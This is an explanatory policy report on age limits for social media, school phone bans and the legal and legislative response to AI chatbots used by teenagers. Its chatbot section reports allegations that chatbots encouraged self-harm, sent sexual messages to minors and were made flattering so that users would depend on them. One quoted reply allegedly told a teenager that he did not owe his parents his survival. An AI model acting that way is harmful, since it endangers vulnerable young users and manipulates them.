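The simple counts are more informative. Daily use barely changed among 12- and 13-year-olds, from 51 to 49 per cent. It fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those aged 16 and over. The gap between the two older groups widened from 2 points to 20. This suggests that the ban may have kept some teenagers from using social media daily, although the researchers had not planned to test this comparison, and Australians can also start learning to drive at 16.

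The study's most quoted finding is that over 85 per cent of under-16s had used a restricted platform in the previous week. Barnes and her colleagues calculated this share from everyone they recruited, including the 26 under-16s who later dropped out. Among those who stayed, the share was about 95 per cent. Some of this use was legal, since children may watch without an account. A better measure of how far the ban had failed is the share of under-16s still using the platforms who did so through their own accounts, which was 62 per cent.

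Others used a fake account or someone else's. Only 2 or 3 per cent used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a device appear to be in another country. Few children needed one when their own accounts still worked.

Two-thirds of the sample lived in New South Wales, and all of these answers were self-reported, though phone screenshots from some participants matched what they had said about their time online. Data from the parental-monitoring company Qustodio, which Kampmark cites, also showed that use of TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat fell but that most children who had used social media before the ban kept using it.

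### Compliance is not well-being

The ban is meant to work in three steps: platforms check ages, children spend less time on social media, and their health improves. Both evaluations mainly measured the first two. eSafety also asked about well-being, and most children reported little or no change, but this is very weak evidence about whether leaving social media helps, because so few had left.

Suppose quitting improves a child's mood by 0.22 standard deviations, the pooled estimate for depressive symptoms from the short trials of young adults. If 4.4 in every 100 children quit, the average improves by about 0.01 standard deviations, which a survey of 803 children couldn't detect. The ban could therefore fail to improve average well-being even if its supporters are right about the harm.

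Better evidence is coming. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that will survey young Australians about their mental health four times. *Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions for under 16s* (Lightfoot and Lewer, 2026) reports that a large trial is due to start in Bradford, northern England, in September 2026. The Australian government must also by law begin an independent review within two years of the ban's start.

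### Penalties and the High Court

On 31 March 2026 eSafety said it had significant concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. By early November it had not taken any of them to court. In eSafety's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, the commissioner told impatient senators that "we do not have a fine-issuing button". The regulator can't impose the main penalty itself, because it has to persuade a judge that a platform failed to take reasonable steps.

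In June the government proposed doubling the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million to A$99 million. The prime minister said there were "still too many children on social media" (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). Reports in early November conflicted on whether the higher maximum already applied. Meta takes in A$99 million (about US$69 million) in revenue in about three hours.

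The same bill's new powers to collect evidence may help more. They would let eSafety question companies that supply age checks. They would also let it demand board minutes and internal emails, according to *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Internal documents were among the plaintiffs' best evidence in the American lawsuits. On 20 October, *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the communications minister saying that the commissioner was preparing her case. Two days later, a separate class action accused Meta of harming Australian children, according to *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (de Guzman, 2026).

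The High Court could still strike down the law. On 3 and 4 November it heard challenges from Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group. Australian judges have found an implied freedom of political communication in the constitution, though it has no equivalent of the First Amendment. A law may restrict that freedom only for a legitimate purpose and in proportion to it. Reddit's lawyer called the ban a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). Reddit also argues that it doesn't belong in the same category as the other platforms, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

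Stephen Lloyd, for the government, answered that the burden was "indirect and modest in extent", partly because children could still see some content without an account. This helps the government in court, but it also means that the ban leaves much of children's exposure in place. Lloyd claimed that the law had proven positive effects, which goes further than either evaluation. He also said it was unclear whether compliance was poor because the technology was weak or because platforms had failed to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026). eSafety's lawyers will need a clearer answer, because a company that used the best available checks may have taken reasonable steps even if many children got through. The judges adjourned without setting a date for their ruling.

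### Britain's six years of preparation

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in November 2017 after seeing a lot of material about self-harm and suicide on Instagram and other sites. Her father spoke publicly about her death in January 2019. That April the government published its *Online Harms White Paper*, which proposed a statutory duty of care with a regulator to enforce it. The legal scholar Lorna Woods and the former civil servant William Perrin had developed the idea by comparing a platform to the owner of a building, who must take reasonable care that visitors are safe.

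The government published a draft bill in May 2021 and introduced a full one in March 2022. Critics objected most to its duties on legal material that might harm adults. They thought these would lead platforms to delete lawful speech. Ministers dropped those duties in November 2022 but kept the ones for children. Two months earlier, a coroner had found that online content contributed to Molly's death "in a more than minimal way". The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023.

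Ofcom, the communications regulator, then spent 18 months consulting on and writing codes for children's safety. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and the child safety duties on 25 July. Britain had five prime ministers between the white paper and July 2025.

The Act requires services to prevent children from encountering pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also protect children from bullying, violent content and dangerous challenges. Under Ofcom's codes, platforms with riskier recommender systems should filter such material out of children's feeds. Services that allow the most harmful kinds of content must use "highly effective" age checks, which can't rely on a self-declared age. Unlike Australia's ban, the Act regulates what a 14-year-old sees.

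A company that follows the codes counts as having met its duty. This gives companies certainty but less reason to deal with risks the codes leave out. Ofcom can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For Meta the limit could approach $20 billion, nearly 300 times Australia's proposed maximum.

Ofcom first used these powers on small targets. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information, and in December it fined the pornography company AVS Group £1 million for inadequate age checks. It fined none of the large social networks that year. A regulator can reasonably start with easy cases, but these are little evidence of whether the duty of care changes how platforms rank their feeds.

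### Age checks and VPNs

British age checks reduced visits to pornography sites by 30 to 50 per cent, according to research that Barnes and colleagues contrast with their own results. A limit of 18 is easier to enforce on these sites because most visitors are well over that age and can prove it with a bank card or document. The sites can also refuse anyone who won't prove their age, while a social network has to sort millions of existing users, including teenagers just under and just over the age limit.

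Part of the fall probably reflects VPN use, since a British visitor who uses a VPN can drop out of the British figures while watching as much as before. VPN subscriptions surged, by more than 1,000 per cent for some providers. Ofcom found that daily VPN use roughly doubled after the checks began, then fell part of the way back. Nobody knows how many of the new users were children, and adults also had a reason to avoid giving identity documents to a pornography site.

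### Britain and others follow Australia

British politicians pursued a ban before they knew what the children's duties would achieve. In January 2026, six months after the duties took effect, the House of Lords voted by 261 to 150 to ban social media for under-16s. The government held a consultation, and in June it announced that it would stop platforms from offering their services to under-16s and add some restrictions that go beyond Australia's. Researchers may now find it hard to separate the effects of the duties from those of the ban. Britain also adopted Australia's model in the same month that the BMJ study provided evidence that platforms weren't applying it properly.

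Indonesia's restrictions took effect in March 2026, according to EMARKETER's *70% of Australian minors still use social media*. France's National Assembly passed a bill for under-15s in January, and The Express Tribune reports that Greece has since adopted a law with the same age limit. Denmark, Malaysia, Norway, Poland, Slovenia, Spain and Türkiye have considered or advanced similar measures, according to Barnes and colleagues and Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Governments were copying Australia's law before anyone had measured its effect on children's health. But as more countries introduce restrictions on different dates, researchers will be able to make the comparisons they lack for the EU's Digital Services Act.

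### Objections to age limits

To identify children, a platform may have to check adults' ages too, and each check creates data that someone could steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a supplier that handled age appeals. The Australian government points to the privacy rules in its law, which require platforms to offer an alternative to government identification and to destroy age-check data after use. These rules reduce the risk, but someone could still steal the data before the platform destroys it.

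Some children lose contact with people they depend on. The Molly Rose Foundation (2026), which Molly Russell's family set up, describes distressed young Australians who told a helpline that they felt cut off. Distress was greatest among younger children, girls and neurodivergent children. Helpline calls don't measure how common this is. In the eSafety survey, 65.4 per cent of children thought the ban had not affected them, and a small proportion felt less connected or found it harder to communicate. The government exempted messaging apps partly for this reason, but these apps mainly connect people who already know each other, and an isolated gay teenager may need to find others like himself.

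Children may also move to services with weaker protection. eSafety found more frequent use of messaging apps and games, and the share of children on the picture-sharing site Pinterest rose from 16.6 to 21.8 per cent. Reddit's share rose from 6.1 to 9.4 per cent, even though the ban covers it. These shifts are still small, as expected when most children haven't had to leave the platforms the ban covers. eSafety can press other services to comply as they grow, and several have already told it they think the law applies to them.

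The objection about design is harder to answer. If a platform is supposed to have no users under 16, the company has less reason to build safer feeds for them, and a child who lies about her age gets the adult version. A child without an account also has no teenage settings or parental controls. The share of parents who didn't know about their child's use rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent, which fits this concern, though the rise appeared only among parents of girls and of 10- to 12-year-olds.

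eSafety replies that the ban puts pressure on design, because it keeps companies with harmful features away from children until their services are "safer by design". That would be a strong incentive if the companies were losing their young users, but so far they have kept most of them. The government has also introduced a bill that would let users switch off recommendation algorithms, according to The Express Tribune. Australia may therefore end up with both kinds of law, as Britain intends to, having started from the opposite end.

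Australian ministers have compared the limit to a minimum drinking age, as iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reported. A drinking age can be worth having even though some teenagers still drink, and the account limit may already be changing expectations. The share of children who thought most kids their age used social media fell by 11 points, much more than use itself. That matters if, as Haidt argues, children stay online mainly because their friends do. But a drinking age depends on shops asking for proof of age, and half of the children who kept their accounts said nobody had asked them for it.

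### The dates for Australia and Britain

The delay for both countries starts with Twenge's 2017 article.

| Rule | First public warning | Binding rule | Change in the product | Measured fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's under-16 account ban | 2017 | November 2024, with duties from December 2025 | Partial, from December 2025 | Not established |
| Britain's duties to protect children | 2017 | October 2023, with duties from July 2025 | July 2025 for age checks on pornography; not established for social media feeds | Not established |

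Australia's ban took effect 15 months after the prime minister promised it, while Britain's duties for children took effect more than six years after its white paper. Both still began about eight years after the warning, because Australia went most of that time without proposing an age limit.

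## Phone bans in schools and changed habits

Australia's account ban relied on platforms to find their own under-age users, and many did this badly. Schools can enforce a phone ban without the platforms' help by making pupils put their phones in a bag, locker or pouch. By March 2026, more than half the world's countries had a national ban on phones in schools. Most had adopted it before there was good evidence of its effects.

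### How the bans spread

In 2018 France banned phones in primary and lower secondary schools, one of the most widely cited early bans according to The Hitavada's *Over half of countries have banned phones in schools*. Few governments followed immediately. American schools largely left phone rules to individual teachers, as Prinstein and Evans (2026) explain in *Cell Phone Policies in Schools*, and New York City had lifted its own ban in 2015, partly so that parents could reach their children. The British government announced a ban in 2021 but dropped it in early 2022 and left the decision to head teachers, according to the University of Birmingham's *A global ban on smartphones in schools*.

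UNESCO, the UN's education agency, counted national bans on phones in schools in 24 per cent of countries in June 2023, 40 per cent in early 2025 and 58 per cent in March 2026, according to Business Today's *Not just distraction* (2026). The bans vary in strictness, and some cover only younger pupils. In the 2025 round of PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, 49.5 per cent of students in OECD countries attended schools that did not allow phones, as إبراهيم (2026) reports in *خبراء وأكاديميون*.

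Florida became the first American state to ban phones during lessons, in May 2023. By late 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia had laws or policies on phones in schools, 22 of them adopted that year. By late October 2026, at least 40 states required schools to ban or restrict phones, according to *Which States Ban or Restrict Cellphones in Schools?*, a running tally by Prothero, Langreo and Klein (2024). More than 20 of them have "bell-to-bell" bans, which cover breaks and lunch as well as lessons. In Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch* (2025), the economist David Figlio complained that policy was far ahead of the evidence, which was "largely people's hunches".

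Schools often restricted phone use before their governments did. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025) found 1,341 English secondary schools eligible for its study, and 1,245 of them already banned recreational phone use during the school day, though no law required it.

### Less phone use, but not clearly more attention

The strictest common way to enforce a phone ban is to lock students' phones in magnetic pouches from when they arrive until they leave. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compared American schools that adopted pouches with similar schools that did not, before and after the change. In schools that adopted pouches, teachers reported that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61 to 13 per cent. Location data showed a smaller fall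 in phone activity, of about 30 per cent by the third year, but these data also include staff phones.

The students did not report paying more attention. They may have turned to their classmates or laptops instead. Some got around the pouch by locking up an old phone or a phone-shaped rock, according to ABC News' *Do school phone bans help students learn?* (2026).

Enforcing the bans also led to more suspensions at first. In *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, Figlio and Özek (2025) found that a ban in a large Florida district increased in-school suspensions of Black students by about 30 per cent in its first year. The increase had mostly faded by the second. Nationally, Allcott and his co-authors found that suspensions rose by about 16 per cent in the first year and then fell back.

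### Small and disputed gains in marks

Every school in the Florida district introduced the ban at the same time, so Figlio and Özek could not compare schools with and without a ban. Instead, they compared schools where students had used their phones heavily before the ban with schools where students had used them less. If phones were holding students back, the ban should have helped the heavy-use schools more.

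In the second year of the phone ban, spring test scores rose by 1.1 percentiles relative to comparison schools. That would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 up by about one place. The true effect could be larger, because the comparison schools had a ban as well. Figlio and Özek (2026) report in *Can Banning Cellphones Save Student Learning?* that average scores across the district rose by about 3.5 percentiles, but other changes may have contributed to that. Students also had fewer unexcused absences, which might explain nearly half of the gain in middle and high schools.

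The two national studies of pouches reached different conclusions. Allcott and colleagues found an average effect on test scores close to zero over three years, and could rule out a gain of more than about 0.008 standard deviations. High schools gained slightly and middle schools lost slightly. *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth*, published by Burland, Carminucci and colleagues in November 2026, covered 3.3 million students at 4,600 schools. It found that students in schools with pouches improved by about 0.01 standard deviations a year more than those in similar schools, which the researchers equate to one or two extra weeks of teaching.

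These numbers look almost identical, but they imply different long-term results. If a school gained 0.01 every year, it would be 0.03 ahead after three years and would average about 0.02 over the period, more than twice the largest gain that Allcott's estimate allows. The teams used different tests, which may explain the disagreement. Thomas Dee, who worked on the earlier study, told the Associated Press that he hoped the gains would accumulate but wasn't comfortable assuming they would after only a few years of bans.

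Even the more optimistic estimate, a gain of 0.01 standard deviations a year, is modest. At that rate, it would take about 30 years to reverse the fall in American eighth-graders' scores between 2013 and 2024, which was roughly 0.3 standard deviations. But phone bans are cheap, so a small gain could still make them worthwhile.

### Mental health and the rest of the day

The English study, SMART Schools, was mainly about mental health. Goodyear and her colleagues surveyed 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 20 schools that banned recreational phone use and 10 that permitted it. On a well-being scale from 14 to 70, pupils at the schools with bans scored about half a point lower after the researchers adjusted for other differences, with a plausible range from 2 points lower to 1 point higher. The researchers had set 3 points as the smallest difference that would matter. They also found no difference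 in anxiety, depression, sleep, marks or classroom behaviour.

The likely reason is that the bans did not reduce total phone use. Pupils at the stricter schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during school than pupils at other schools, but about as long over the whole weekday. They may have made up the time at home, or they may already have been heavier phone users. A survey at one point in time can't separate these explanations.

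The study also provides little evidence about phones in lessons. Nine of the ten permissive schools allowed phones only at certain times or in certain places, usually at break and lunch, so it mainly compared schools with and without phones at break.

The American pouch study is more encouraging. Students' well-being fell by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first year, but by the second year after adoption it was about 0.16 higher than expected from the comparison schools. That is a larger benefit than adults got from four weeks without Facebook. However, the later figure comes only from schools that adopted pouches early, and they may differ from the rest. Most of the English bans were only a year or two old, so an early dip might have hidden a later benefit there. Abrahamsson's study of Norwegian middle schools, which Allcott and colleagues summarise, also found less bullying and fewer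 mental health consultations after bans.

A school ban doesn't cover most of the time in which social media might do harm. School takes up seven hours a day for 180 days a year, which is less than a quarter of a teenager's waking hours, and it doesn't include the late evenings, when teenagers lose sleep because of their phones. Dee suggests that the results may be disappointing because the damage comes from phone use outside school.

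### Why people stay when they would rather everyone left

A student who gives up TikTok alone may miss what her friends are talking about, but under a school ban her friends lose access too. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters by asking more than 1,000 American college students how much money each would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The answers had real stakes because the researchers would later make some students an offer based on them.

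Researchers found that the average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave while everyone else stayed. They then asked about a shutdown for all participating students at the university, including the person answering. The average user would have paid $24 to make that happen.

Together the two answers show how much the average user loses by being left out. She would be $24 worse off on a campus where everyone uses TikTok than on one where no one does, and another $55 worse off if she alone quit.

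| Situation over four weeks | Value to the average TikTok user |
|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$24 |
| Everyone else uses it, but she doesn't | −$79 |

She keeps using TikTok because −$24 is better than −$79, even though she would prefer $0 to either, so her use is poor evidence that the app makes her better off. The effect was weaker for Instagram, where users would have paid only $6 for everyone to leave. Students wanted to keep map apps even if everyone else lost them too, so the results don't just reflect a dislike of technology.

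About 40 per cent of TikTok users and just over half of Instagram users were not in this trap, because they would not have paid for a shutdown. The participants were also adults, and only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. In Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' *Product market traps in social media* (2026), only a third of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, so students who would welcome a month off together may not want to abolish the app.

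Agreeing to leave together may not be enough either, because a teenager whose friends have all promised to quit would still have a reason to break the promise. When the researchers told TikTok users that the other students would also receive offers to leave, the users still wanted $39 to quit.

### Parents' pacts and voluntary cuts

Some parents have agreed with one another to delay their children's first smartphones. Wait Until 8th, an American pledge that began in 2017, asks parents to wait until at least the end of eighth grade, when children are about 14. The pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same grade have signed, so that no child is the only one without a phone. In 2023, parents' associations at eight primary schools in Greystones, Ireland, agreed on a similar voluntary code. The British group Smartphone Free Childhood launched its own pact in 2024, which had about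 100,000 signatures by early 2025.

Signatures on the pacts don't show how many parents kept to them, or how many would have waited anyway. The pacts had not changed the general habit in the United States by 2024, when 57 per cent of children aged 11 and 12 and 95 per cent of teenagers had their own smartphone, according to figures in Figlio and Özek.

Survey evidence that teenagers are cutting back on social media is mixed. In a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2024, 44 per cent of American teenagers said they had cut back, but 46 per cent said they were online almost constantly, the same share as two years earlier. A 2025 *Financial Times* analysis of surveys in about 50 countries by the research company GWI found that daily time on social media fell by almost a tenth between 2022 and the end of 2024, though not in North America. The fall was largest among teenagers and people in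 their twenties. Many of the school bans came later, so they can explain little of it.

### Why schools could move quickly

Schools had advantages over the regulators and courts. A teacher can see a phone, whereas a platform has to estimate a stranger's age. A phone rule also governs what pupils do at school, not what a company publishes, so it avoids most of the free-speech disputes that held up American state laws. Teachers also saw pupils using phones every day, and in a 2024 survey by the National Education Association, a teachers' union, 83 per cent of respondents favoured bans for the whole school day.

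These advantages existed in 2018 too, when France acted and most countries did not. Britain dropped its plan because of opposition from school leaders, not platforms. PBS's *A majority of U.S. states now have laws banning or regulating cellphones* reported that American parents worried they could not reach their children during a school shooting. Only one student in ten supported a ban in a 2025 survey. Governments could act quickly because they did not need the platforms, but they still had to want to act. Alarm about teenagers' mental health and falling test scores probably helped persuade them, and once Florida had passed its law, legislators from both parties copied it. Surveys described in *Are Teens Starting to Accept Cellphone Bans?* (Prothero, 2026) show that students have since become more accepting of the rules.

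### The dates for schools

The delay for distraction starts no later than 2016, when the economists Beland and Murphy published evidence that test scores rose after English schools banned phones. The delay for mental health starts with Twenge's 2017 article. Phone bans did not require the platforms to change anything, so the third stage here covers what pupils did.

| Harm | First public warning | Binding rule | Change in behaviour | Measured fall in harm |
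|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction at school | 2016 at the latest | 2018 in France; May 2023 in Florida; at least 40 US states by October 2026 | Much less phone use at school, from autumn 2023 in the Florida district | Less phone use in class; gains in marks small and disputed |
| Harm to teenagers' mental health | 2017 | The same rules | No clear fall in use over the whole day | Not established |

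It took about two years to get from the warning about distraction to a binding rule in France, seven in Florida and nine in the 22 American states that acted in 2025. Behaviour changed quickly after that. In the Florida district's high schools, location data showed 46 phone visits a day per 100 students before the ban and 10 a day in the first two months of the next school year.

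## Whether the response to AI chatbots for teenagers came faster

Governments were still working out what to do about social media when teenagers began talking to AI chatbots. Parents again complained of compulsive use, sexual messages and self-harm, and many of the same lawyers, attorneys general and senators took up their complaints. The first American laws on chatbots came a little over two years after the first credible warning, compared with six years for the first state laws on teenagers' social media accounts.

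Teenagers had taken up chatbots quickly too. Robbie Torney told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that seven in ten American teenagers used them and that only 37 per cent of those teenagers' parents knew (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). A 2026 Pew survey found that 64 per cent of teenagers used them, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

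### From the first warning to the first laws

The earliest complaints concerned companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character over many conversations. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of one such app, Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, because the app did not check ages and gave children unsuitable replies. A month later, testers posing as teenagers published unsafe answers from Snapchat's new chatbot. The delay therefore starts in February 2023, although many people first heard of the danger from a lawsuit 20 months later.

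| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, opens to the public |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Italy's order against Replika |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over her son's death |
| May 2025 | New York enacts a law on AI companions; a judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed |
| August 2025 | The Raine family sues OpenAI |
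| September 2025 | The FTC opens an inquiry into seven companies |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243, its law on companion chatbots |
| November 2025 | New York's duties begin; Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | California's duties begin |
| August 2026 | A Senate committee approves three bills on children and AI |
| October 2026 | Nine more states sue OpenAI, after Florida in June; Character.AI files for bankruptcy |

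Campaigners also moved early. In April 2025 the advocacy group Common Sense Media, with help from a Stanford laboratory, advised that children should not use companion chatbots at all, according to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law assessment says* (2025). The FTC's inquiry asked Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI and others how they tested their chatbots' effects on children, but it was a study and could not itself lead to a fine. Parents testified to the Senate five days after the inquiry opened. Senator Josh Hawley said he had asked executives from Meta and other companies to attend, but they declined, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript US Senate Hearing on Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*.

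### Why Section 230 may not protect a chatbot

Section 230 stopped most lawsuits against social media companies because other users had written the posts. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt herself, no other user wrote the message, and the company that trained and runs the model seems at least partly responsible for it. When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not cover such text, and the two legislators who wrote the law have said so.

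Companies can answer that a model learned its phrases from other people's writing and that the user's prompts steer its replies. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from other sites, so a chatbot that quotes a web page word for word might deserve the same protection. The case for protection is much weaker when the chatbot produces a sentence that nobody had written before.

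By late October 2026, only one court had made a substantive ruling in a case about harm from a chatbot, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of the court records. Section 230 was not one of the main defences in that case. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that courts have rejected Section 230 for chatbots.

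That ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that an app is not a product. On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by* (2025) reported this as a rejection of the First Amendment defence, though she had only declined to accept it before seeing the evidence.

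Conway also ruled that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about its defects, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Judges in the social media cases had made much the same distinction between features and posts. The distinction is harder to make for a chatbot, because an affectionate manner is both a design choice and a quality of the words.

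The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and permanently ended the case on 15 October, so a jury never heard the evidence. Garcia had sued less than three years after the app launched, but after two years of litigation no court had decided, on full evidence, whether a chatbot's output is speech.

### What New York and California require

New York's law requires companies that offer AI companions to look for signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to crisis services. They must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person.

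California's SB 243, which adds protections for minors, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, but not customer-service bots. A company must say that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. To offer the chatbot, the company must also have a published procedure for preventing it from producing material about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services.

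If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, a right that the federal Take It Down Act does not give families.

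The break reminder is the weakest part. A teenager who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every evening will never see one, though she spends more than 1,000 hours a year with the chatbot. Teenagers who do see the reminder can ignore it, as most participants in the Carleton University experiments ignored the stricter limits they had agreed to. The duties towards minors also depend on whether the company knows a user is a minor, so a company that never checks ages may owe them to few users.

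On the day he signed California's SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept from children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or sexual conduct. He feared that it would amount to a ban. Washington and Oregon passed their own companion-chatbot laws in spring 2026.

### The cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that the company's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI called his death a tragedy but denied causing it. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about having suicidal thoughts years before he started using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

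Juries in the social media trials faced the same problem of deciding whether a troubled teenager would have become ill anyway. The evidence about a chatbot is better, because the company has a full transcript of what it told one person, whereas a feed's effect has to be pieced together from thousands of posts. But both sides can quote the transcript. OpenAI relies on the whole chat history, while the complaints rely on individual replies. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes one in which ChatGPT allegedly told Adam that he did not owe his parents his survival.

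In February 2026 a California court put twelve such cases under one judge, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, as Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported. The cases were still at an early stage. The judge had approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

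OpenAI argues that product liability law does not cover ChatGPT because it is a service. Judge Kuhl had also doubted that this law fits apps, but K.G.M. won her case against Meta and YouTube by proving negligence. The families suing OpenAI also claim negligence, so their cases could still reach a jury even if OpenAI wins on product liability.

State attorneys general have copied their case against Meta more directly. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight states followed on 14 October, seven weeks after the Meta settlement. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the eight complaints. The states say that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not, made it flattering and humanlike so that users would depend on it, and collected children's data without proper consent. Texas brought similar claims later that month, according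 to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

These suits came less than four years after ChatGPT's release, whereas the states sued Meta 13 years after Instagram's. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, but only eight sued OpenAI on 14 October. Seven of the eight are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has protections for young users that many rivals lack, and that states should make policy for the whole industry, "not just one company". By 25 October no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to Moen.

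### What the companies changed

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. It began estimating users' ages in January 2026 and launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards, that August. Character.AI went further in November 2025 by stopping under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Meta had never given up teenage users in this way.

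In October 2025 OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people out of 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated model behaved as the company wanted 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent. This is good evidence that the product changed, but nobody has measured whether fewer users hurt themselves.

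Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut the service if no suitable buyer appeared. Lawsuits can evidently threaten a small company more than $17 billion threatens Meta, though Character.AI did not say how much of its trouble came from lawsuits. Closing the service would not necessarily protect teenagers, who could move to another app.

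### Congress, and attempts to override the states

On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved three bills about children and AI alongside the Kids Online Safety Act. The CHATBOT Act, by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would give parents control over how their children use chatbots. The committee approved it unanimously, according to its *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Another of the bills covers toys that contain AI.

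The third, Senator Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, would limit manipulative design, ban advertising to minors through chatbots and restrict the use of their data to train models. The committee removed a provision letting individuals sue, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that still supported the bill.

Some senators wanted to go further. Cruz had earlier voted for Hawley's bill to ban minors from companion chatbots, according to the Miami Herald. The House's rival child safety package also contains rules for chatbots, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. But all these bills face the same January deadline as the Kids Online Safety Act, and the House and Senate disagree about chatbots for some of the same reasons they disagree about social media. Common Sense Media complains in *Protecting Kids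 in the AI Era* that Congress has "essentially refused to address" AI's risks to children.

Meanwhile, Republicans in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Blackburn, the sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, opposed the measure because it could have blocked state laws that protect children, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. He also told officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety.

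In spring 2026 the department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's AI law, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). The state had passed the law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and had already postponed it once. By then, companion chatbots for teenagers were one of the few areas of AI that a state could regulate with some sympathy from Washington.

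### School limits on generative AI

Schools reacted fastest, but not consistently. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on its school network within weeks of the chatbot's release. New York City did the same in January 2023 but reversed its decision that May. In September 2026, both districts announced new limits on generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

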